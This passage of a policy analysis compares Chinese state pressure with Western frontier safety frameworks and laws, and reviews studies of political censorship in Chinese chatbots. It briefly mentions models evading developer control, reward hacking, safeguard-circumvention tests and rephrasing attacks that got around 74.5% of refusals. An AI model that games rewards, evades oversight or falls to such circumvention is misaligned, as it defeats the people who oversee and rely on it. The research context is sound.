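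CAICT's announcement names the institutes that presented the framework and mentions "signatory companies", but does not list any. CAICT's January 2026 report gives 22 signatories for the older AIIA pledge, five more than the original 17. Those five may therefore have joined the older pledge, and the July framework may never have had its own list of companies. Because the record is so unclear, DeepSeek's supposed absence is poor evidence of its attitude to safety.

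In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still listed DeepSeek as having no public safety framework. According to Ma's report on Chinese firms' security measures, around the start of December DeepSeek published a policy on releasing its most advanced models. If this policy sets clear thresholds and consequences, DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, will have come closer to meeting their central requirement than Zhipu had by mid-2026.

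### Western promises and their weakening

A frontier safety framework is a set of if-then rules in which the developer names a dangerous ability, decides how to test for it, and states what it will do if a model has it. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. At the "Critical" level, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

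Not all frameworks are this specific. Of the 12 that METR compared, nine included thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine included conditions for halting a model's release, and eight included conditions for halting its development. The frameworks most often covered the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.

AI companies have found promises to pause development the hardest to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safety measures were inadequate. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic cited collective action problems, meaning that a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals and may not make the world any safer. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally.

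Other parts of the frameworks became stronger. Anthropic now promises an outside review about once a year of whether it has followed its main procedures, and Google DeepMind added manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models to its framework. These changes make the companies easier to supervise, but they don't replace a promise to stop.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that they support having the option to slow or pause development. The Future of Life Institute notes that this would take effect only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. Chinese companies' commitments therefore matter abroad, because American companies have an easy reason not to stop if nobody can tell what a Chinese developer has promised or whether it has complied.

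### Laws that replace some promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements, with a general reporting deadline of 72 hours. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these laws with one in Illinois, which also requires an annual independent audit.

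The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, and those that don't sign it must show compliance in another way. The code requires developers to have a safety framework before they put a model on the market, and the framework must define at least one level of risk that the model has not yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have taken no public position.

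These laws leave companies a lot of room to set their own safety rules. SB 53 makes a developer follow its own framework, but no California law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release, as Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. SB 53 required Anthropic to have a framework, but it did not stop the company from dropping the framework's strictest promise, its pause commitment, less than two months after the law took effect.

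California may go further. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory outside verification, auditors based inside companies, and kill switches. The state released its next steps on 18 November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). But a draft federal law would override state laws on AI model development for three years, though Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody has formally introduced it in Congress.

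### State pressure, promises and framework laws compared

| | State pressure in China | Voluntary promises | Laws requiring frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enforceability** | Strong for public services, unpredictable elsewhere | Depends on reputation | Fines, but companies set many of their own limits |
| **Risks covered** | Mostly content, data and ordinary cybersecurity | Frontier risks in the Seoul text, mostly ordinary risks in the AIIA's | Frontier risks |
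| **Transparency** | Assessments go to regulators | Detailed at some Western companies, general in China | Public frameworks and official incident reports |
| **Durability under competition** | Applies to domestic rivals together, but weakens when growth is the priority | Poor for promises to pause | Better, unless politicians repeal or override the law |
| **Speed of adjustment** | Days for a warning, months for a rule | Immediate, in either direction | Months to years |

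State pressure is much easier to enforce than voluntary commitments. The CAC can keep a chatbot off the market, while a company that ignores the AIIA pledge faces no stated penalty. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is small for a large developer, although breaking a published promise also brings bad publicity and legal trouble. China's enforcement advantage is smaller for frontier risks, because officials can enforce only the requirements they have set, and the binding tests don't cover whether a model can help make a weapon.

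The Western frameworks and laws are clearly better in their choice of risks. SB 53 covers AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that evade their developers' control. Chinese officials discuss the same dangers, but mainly in guidance. Chinese rules do more about some everyday harms, such as unlabelled deepfakes, that frontier frameworks mostly leave out. A country could reasonably want both kinds of rule.

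The public learns less about companies' safety work from Chinese regulation than from voluntary commitments. A user can look up Lantern's filing number but cannot read the safety assessment behind it. The AIIA disclosures provide slightly more information. Western frameworks let critics compare a company's actions with its words, which is how outsiders noticed that Anthropic had removed its pause commitment. The AIIA pledge never included a promise to pause, so its signatories could not break one. If they have no record of broken promises, that may simply be because they promised very little.

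Competition should weaken state pressure less than it weakens voluntary commitments, at least inside China. If the CAC delayed every model that failed a biology test, Alibaba would not lose customers to DeepSeek by being careful. Anthropic's voluntary commitments did not protect it from less careful competitors in this way. But governments compete with one another too. The CAC softened its generative AI rules in 2023, when the economy was weak and China was behind in AI, and similar worries could lead it to soften a rule on frontier risks. They could also lead Congress to weaken American state laws.

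Voluntary promises can change fastest, although speed is not always good for safety. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.2 by the end of April. Chinese officials can also act quickly, and they brought the 2023 draft rule on generative AI into force in about four months. New York's law will take effect more than a year after the governor signed it. Informal pressure is faster than formal rules, but a company warned about today's agents learns little about what officials will expect from next year's model.

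China has the strongest means of enforcement, and the Western companies wrote the most relevant tests. The newer laws are meant to make companies follow their own frameworks. An obvious next step for China would be to use its existing powers to require similar frameworks.

### Should China require safety frameworks by law?

Zhang and colleagues propose that the CAC require a frontier safety framework and tests for dangerous abilities as a condition of approval. They argue that this would suit China's emergency system, which begins with prevention and early warning. The national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A framework would turn that general concern into specific instructions for developers.

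For the start-up that makes Lantern, the change would add two items to its filing. The first would be a document listing abilities Lantern does not yet have, such as guiding a novice through the main steps of making a nerve agent, and the safeguards the company would add if a later model gained them. The second would be test results, for which Zhang and colleagues suggest the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for frontier risks. Regulators could set the thresholds themselves or let companies set them, as California does.

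The best argument for a binding rule is that voluntary promises have failed when they were hardest to keep. A rule would protect a careful Chinese company from falling behind a careless domestic competitor. It would also require fairly little extra work, since companies already prepare safety documents and run tests before filing. And it would give foreign governments something to check when China calls for international cooperation on AI safety.

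Filing does not cover published weights or models that a company uses only internally, so a requirement tied to filing would miss some of the most dangerous cases. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring developers to explain how they review risks before using a frontier model extensively inside the company. A Chinese rule would need to apply to the most capable models regardless of how developers use or release them.

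Companies could also comply formally without changing their practices. Mistral signed the European code, yet the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from it by June 2026. The institute also complains that existing frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. A Chinese company that writes its own thresholds could set them so high that no model would reach them for years. Regulators could prevent this by setting the thresholds themselves, but fixed limits would go out of date quickly.

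Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. Frameworks work best for dangers that people can foresee and measure, and they depend on good tests. Companies that audit themselves may hide bad results, and officials may impose rigid requirements. Testing capacity is also a concern. CAICT's benchmark nominally covered a wide range of risks in 2024, but AI Safety in China found that the results CAICT published in 2025 covered only false answers and the security of coding models.

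Open-weight developers have a different objection. Mistral told Axios that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else. Chinese developers could say the same. This is a good argument for letting outsiders examine models, but it doesn't address customers who want to remove safety controls. A framework could allow most open releases while requiring companies to hold back the few models that cross a serious threshold.

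Some Chinese legal scholars want requirements that go beyond filing. In early 2026, a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined a model AI law that would require developers to monitor and assess extreme risks throughout a system's life and to take technical measures against catastrophic loss of control. According to AI Safety in China, it is unclear whether or when the country will pass a general AI law. TC260 could act sooner by adding a framework and a few tests to its security standard, but when it last revised the standard, it removed the only sentence about weapons and self-copying AI.

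## How good is the evidence that state pressure causes the safety work?

Requiring safety frameworks would help only if official requirements change what Chinese AI companies do. The evidence that they do is fairly good for political content, because researchers can test a model's refusals directly. For frontier risks, such as a model helping with weapons, most of the evidence is suggestive timing and private conversations.

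### What would count as proof?

Suppose the CAC announced in March that from June every public chatbot must refuse detailed questions about making dangerous viruses. To find out whether the rule changed Lantern, the Hangzhou start-up's chatbot, a researcher could look for:

- **A change at the right time.** Lantern refused 40 percent of these questions in February and 95 percent in June.
- **No similar change where the rule does not apply.** The model that the start-up sells privately to banks still refused about 40 percent in June.
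- **An account from the people who decided.** Managers said, or their emails showed, that staff retrained Lantern to comply.

The comparison with the banks' model is especially useful because a frightening news story or a better training method would probably have changed both products.

Evidence that state pressure causes companies' safety work is hard to get in China. Companies help write the standards, so they may change their models months before a rule takes effect, and a before-and-after comparison could miss those changes. They also often use the same trained model in products that a rule covers and products that it doesn't, so comparing those products may not show the rule's effect either. Managers who depend on officials' goodwill cannot easily say in public that a rule made no difference.

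Some platforms' suspension of role-play features in July 2026 comes close to meeting this standard. The rules on companion chatbots had just taken effect, and the lawyer who reported the suspensions attributed them to the new requirements.

Officials have also described changes at named companies. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes a report on the CAC's website about the 2025 campaign against AI misuse. According to the report, Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and set strict rules for collecting web pages, while 360 and DeepInsight Technology improved the software that blocks politically sensitive and pornographic content. The report links official pressure to specific engineering work, but it is the officials' own account of a campaign they wanted to present as a success. The quoted passages include no figures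 for how the companies' models behaved before and after.

There is less evidence that state pressure causes safety work on frontier risks. Z.ai's delay of the GLM-5.3 weights came a few weeks after Xi's speech on loss of control, but the company has not publicly linked the two. The Future of Life Institute judged that Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect regulation, but it did not test this.

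### What developers told visitors in Shanghai

The most direct testimony about motives comes from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026. Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, talked with heads of laboratories, people close to the regulators and other participants, and found that laboratories generally treat safety as compliance. Graylin and his colleagues also wrote in their notes that developers already find the government's rules burdensome.

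If Graylin is right, state pressure causes most of the safety work at these laboratories, and they would do little about risks that the rules leave out. That is roughly what he found. He reports fairly thin attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and almost none to loss of control.

Graylin does not name the people he spoke to or say how many there were. Some had an obvious interest in what he would report in Washington. They most often asked for the United States to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. Several argued that if Americans really cared about safety, they would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power, because a laboratory short of it is more likely to cut corners. That may be true, but people who want more chips would have a reason to say it even if it were not.

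The finding about compliance is more believable because it doesn't make the laboratories look good. A laboratory head trying to impress a foreign visitor would be more likely to exaggerate the company's concern about catastrophic risks. However, developers who want lighter rules might overstate how much of their safety work is compulsory.

Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference for the same institute, formed a different impression, partly because he was listening to different people. He describes a presentation by Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, who treated safety as an engineering problem and wanted to test models and agents throughout their development. Triolo concluded that the laboratory no longer sees safety mainly as content moderation or compliance. But Zhou was speaking in public, and his laboratory stands to gain if officials decide that China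 needs more testing. We also can't infer much from his laboratory about what happens at DeepSeek or Moonshot.

Most of the companies' known steps on frontier risks came after the conference. By early December, Z.ai had delayed releasing its weights, MiniMax had limited its M4 model and DeepSeek had published a policy on releasing advanced models. No known binding rule required these steps. Either attitudes changed quickly after July, or "compliance" was already too simple a description.

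Other interviews with developers cover narrower subjects. The Z.ai product director was explaining a commercial decision when telling Cheung and Wang that American customers wanted downloadable models. The Future of Life Institute's survey covered companies' practices, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer it. To study motives, researchers could anonymously survey safety staff at several companies about which tasks they would drop if the filing requirement disappeared.

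### Do Chinese models refuse more when the subject is China?

Researchers can learn more from the models, because anyone can ask many of them the same question. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that censors had removed from social media. They asked each model every question in up to 100 separate conversations.

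When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek's 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10 percent. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. Some Chinese models also gave false answers, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

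Pan and Xu then looked at 30 less sensitive questions from the same set, and the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller. If the Chinese models had simply been less capable or more cautious, the gap should have remained.

The study also has a rough before-and-after comparison. The version of ChatGLM it tested, which had a low refusal rate, was released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, while the other three Chinese models came out later. But ChatGLM's academic origins could explain its low refusal rate just as well. Pan and Xu say their study does not prove that regulation caused the censorship.

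Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used a better-controlled design. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. A request to organise a petition, for instance, could be set in China, in a foreign democracy or in an invented country. They put these requests, in English, to four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) and four American ones:

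| Where the request is set | Refused by Chinese models | Refused by American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented country | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave detailed advice on a petition in a Canadian city. When the cities were Chinese, it refused and recommended official channels instead.

General caution cannot explain a difference of about 62 percentage points between otherwise identical requests. The refusals also resemble Chinese censorship of social media, which earlier research found targeted collective action more than criticism. The Chinese models refused 59.7 percent of requests to organise people but 32.6 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. They still refused 53.7 percent of requests to organise people for activities that supported the government.

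The American models also refused more often when the setting was China, although they do not need the CAC's approval. Something other than Chinese regulation must explain that increase, and it could explain part of the increase in the Chinese models too. Liu and colleagues suggest three possible causes for the Chinese models' behavior: developers being overcautious because the rules are unclear, safety training that also affects responses about politics, and training data that includes state media. Their experiment cannot show how much each contributes.

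*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek's written reasoning with its final answers and found facts in the reasoning that were missing from the answers. A lack of information in the model is therefore a poor explanation for many of the omissions.

### Political refusals and other refusals

If state pressure made Chinese models safer in general, they should also be good at refusing harmful requests unrelated to politics. Liu and colleagues tested Chinese and American models on 58 political requests, such as help with manipulating an election, and 58 equally severe requests about other harms. The difference between the two groups' refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests.

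That difference could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence of a special focus on politics. About a quarter of the 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four produce a difference at least that large (p = 0.243), and the difference disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini. The study therefore does not show whether Chinese safety training concentrates on politics at the expense of other harms.

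Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compared how models internally represent sensitive Chinese politics and harmful requests. A concept often corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, which researchers can find by comparing how the model processes two sets of prompts. Frank found a direction for each topic and measured their similarity on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Microsoft and 01.AI, the similarity was close to zero at nearly every depth tested. In one Zhipu model it reached 0.93, but fell to 0.16 when Frank used a broader set of political prompts.

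Weakening the political direction reduced censorship without disrupting the models' refusals of harmful requests, apart from the Zhipu case, which was unclear. Conversely, training a model to avoid Tiananmen probably wouldn't make it better at refusing to help with a nerve agent, though the company might gain staff and testing tools that it could use for both.

Frank also screened 46 models with pairs of similar questions, one about China and one about a Western country, and got usable results for 38. Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B censored the question about China 74 percentage points more often than the Western one. The difference was 9 points for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and zero for MiniMax, so companies subject to the same law behave very differently. An earlier version of the screen, with eight questions per group instead of 32, had put Kimi's difference at 88 points, which is a good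 reason to distrust small tests of this kind.

Later versions of Qwen suggest that rules could also lead a model to give the party's version of events instead of refusing to answer. On 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, the refusal rate rose from 6 percent in a September 2024 model to 25 percent in an April 2025 model, then fell to zero in two models released in February 2026. Those two models answered almost everything, but with the party's version. Another AI model judged whether the answers followed that version, and its scores are only a rough guide.

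China's filing tests encourage this behaviour, because they penalise a model that refuses too many ordinary questions about China's politics and history. But that limit dates from February 2024, before all of these models, so the timing does not show that the tests caused the change. Alibaba may instead have decided that customers dislike refusals.

### Chinese and English prompts

Chinese rules may make a model refuse more often in Chinese than in English, since most users in China write in Chinese, but such a gap can also have other causes. Zhipu's GLM-Z1 answered all 32 of Frank's sensitive questions in English but refused some in Chinese, including questions about Tiananmen and Hong Kong. Phi-4, made by the American company Microsoft, also refused more often in Chinese.

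American chatbots can have the same problem. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The CAC does not regulate OpenAI or Anthropic, so the most likely cause is training data. Decades of censorship have removed much criticism from the Chinese-language internet, and state media supply a large amount of text. The government can therefore influence a model without pressuring its developer.

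Pan and Xu found much smaller differences between languages within each model than between models from developers in different countries. This suggests that Chinese-language training data explains only part of the censorship.

Liu and colleagues found that the form of censorship also changes with the language. When they repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models evaded 23 percent of political requests without openly refusing, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting only refusals will therefore miss much of the censorship in Chinese.

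### Apps and downloaded weights

The Interim Measures cover public chatbots but not the publication of weights, so comparing chatbots with published weights should show what the rules do. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested the online chatbots of Baidu, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and Alibaba in March 2025. They asked 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, repeated each test five times, and recorded the data sent between the chatbot and the user's browser.

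Researchers found filters outside the models that could block a question, a web search or an answer. In some cases the company's server had already sent nearly the whole answer to the user's computer before a filter replaced it with an error message, so the filter blocked the answer after the model had begun giving it. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filters.

The filters are probably the clearest sign of regulation's effect, because they are part of the service that the rules cover. The evidence would be stronger if the same companies ran versions without the filters for foreign users, but Ablove and colleagues did not compare domestic and foreign versions.

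The downloaded models are censored too. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censored even when it ran on a private computer. They had first removed any prompt that one of three American models flagged as unsafe. In 97 percent of cases R1 gave a stock answer praising China or repeating its official position, and in the rest it refused.

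Regulation can explain censorship in downloaded models even though the rules do not apply to downloads. The filing tests measure a model's answers before any filter changes them, so a company that uses the same weights for its public chatbot and its open release has to train some of the censorship into those weights. The open release is therefore not a clean example of a model built without regulation.

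Naseh and colleagues also tried their prompts on DeepSeek-V3, which was released a month before R1 and censored only about 13 percent of them. The same regulations applied to both models, so the difference must come partly from DeepSeek's own choices. But the method exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose the prompts because R1 censored them, and almost any other model would have censored fewer.

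Researchers could avoid many of these problems by asking the same models the same questions every week. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a tool that does something similar with models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. If it was running when a new Chinese rule took effect, it could show whether DeepSeek's answers changed and OpenAI's did not. Adding questions about biology or cyberattacks would extend this method to frontier risks, which no comparable study covers.

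### Other reasons to do safety work

**Foreign customers and laws** cannot explain political censorship, because few customers abroad want a chatbot that avoids discussing Tiananmen. They explain work on frontier risks better, since the laboratories' foreign revenue is growing and there is talk in the United States of banning some open-weight models. Foreign laws already in force, such as the European Union's, have had less visible influence so far.

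**Concern for reputation** could explain the well-publicised steps of late 2026 but not the earlier record. A company that did safety work mainly to look responsible would presumably publicise it, yet Chinese companies have published safety results for very few of their models.

**Commercial reliability** is a convincing motive for work on agents, such as DeepSeek's research on reward hacking, because such work makes the product better. The same motive gives companies little reason to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

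Employees' own concern about safety surely plays some part. Z.ai's chief executive signed the call for a ban on superintelligence without any known official request, but signing a statement requires little sacrifice. It would be stronger evidence if employees had delayed a profitable product against the wishes of both officials and investors.

**Scarce computing power** might explain why companies do so little testing, but it is not very convincing as the main reason. The British cyberattack tests were cheap to run, at least for a company that trains such models, and Graylin himself describes the shortage as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". The shortage probably does more harm to expensive safety research, which may involve training a model several times.

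**Scientific norms** had an unusually well-documented influence in one case. In September 2025, DeepSeek's paper on R1 appeared on the cover of *Nature*, and the journal published the referees' comments and DeepSeek's replies. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek responded to the referees by toning down descriptions that made the model sound human and clarifying technical details, including some about its training data and safety.

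The published work includes about nine pages on R1's safety, covering general tests, more specific scenarios and attempts to get around its safeguards. The referees clearly prompted some of DeepSeek's disclosure, but *Scientific American*'s account does not establish that they prompted the tests, some of which DeepSeek may have run before submitting the paper.

The case also shows that dates can be misleading. The referees had asked for clarifications well before the *Nature* paper was published. But TC260 published version 2.0 of its safety framework in the same month as the paper, so someone who compared only the dates might think that DeepSeek had responded to officials.

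Peer review has its own limits. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, a post by an AI governance researcher, describes a later published critique of the R1 study's methods and ethical governance. DeepSeek had also already released R1 in January, so the review could not stop the release, though it could improve what people knew about the model.

These causes can reinforce one another. A filing rule might lead a company to hire its first safety team, and a member of that team who worries about biological weapons might then persuade managers to pay for tests that no rule requires. State pressure would then have indirectly helped cause those tests.

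### Missing records and shared sources

The documents that could settle many of these questions exist but are not public. A researcher could learn more from comparing the first drafts and final versions of 100 of the companies' filing assessments than from all the studies of refusals. Informal pressure is even harder to trace, because an official can ask for a change by phone or over dinner without leaving a written record.

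Both sides also have reasons to exaggerate the state's influence. The CAC wants its campaigns to look effective, and a company wants officials to believe that it took their advice. With foreign customers, though, the company may prefer to present the same measure as its own idea. Either account could be true, but a researcher who sees only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion about why the company adopted the measure.

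Much of the English-language information about Chinese AI safety comes from a small group of people. Concordia AI writes the *AI Safety in China* newsletter and an annual report, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitor and hosts a safety forum at the Shanghai conference. Gabriel Wagner, Erik Lindblad or both signed most of the newsletter's issues in the second half of 2026. Concordia has good access through its place in TC260's working group and publishes unflattering results, but it is not a detached observer.

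Sources that look separate can also depend on each other. Pan and Xu support their description of CAC audits with a quotation from the Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and Sheehan, so a reader who found the claim in both places might count it twice. The China Media Project notes that two scientists who contributed to the national security standard had also written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. This collaboration wasn't improper and probably helped the Carnegie researchers understand the standard, but it means some of the best-known foreign analysts and some of the people they write about know each other well.

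The China Media Project thinks such analysts have been too quick to conclude that Chinese and Western ideas of safety are converging. It specialises in propaganda and censorship, which may make it more likely to notice political control. Readers who do not know Chinese depend on both groups to choose which documents to translate.

### From official demand to lower risk

In the table below, "strong" means outsiders can check the evidence or several independent studies agree. "Moderate" means there is direct evidence with an important gap. "Weak" means the evidence is mainly timing, a few tests or the accounts of interested parties.

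| Link in the chain | Political content | Everyday harms, such as deepfakes and unsafe companion apps | Frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials ask for safety work | **Strong:** binding rules and tests | **Strong:** binding rules and campaigns | **Moderate:** speeches and guidance, but no binding test |
| Companies do the work | **Strong:** visible filters and trained refusals | **Moderate:** suspended features and official reports of changes | **Moderate:** a few companies have delayed releases, limited models or published policies |
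| Companies do it because officials asked | **Moderate:** refusals depend heavily on whether the subject is China, but no study follows models before and after a rule | **Moderate:** some features disappeared as new rules took effect | **Weak:** the dates fit, but so do foreign pressure and commercial motives |
| The work changes how products behave | **Strong:** large differences in controlled tests | **Weak:** few public measurements | **Weak:** better results on some tests, but poor safeguards on cyberattacks and biology |
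| The change lowers the risk | **Weak:** automated rephrasing got around 74.5% of the Chinese models' initial refusals in English | **No direct evidence:** no count of harms before and after | **No direct evidence:** users can also retrain downloaded models to remove safeguards |
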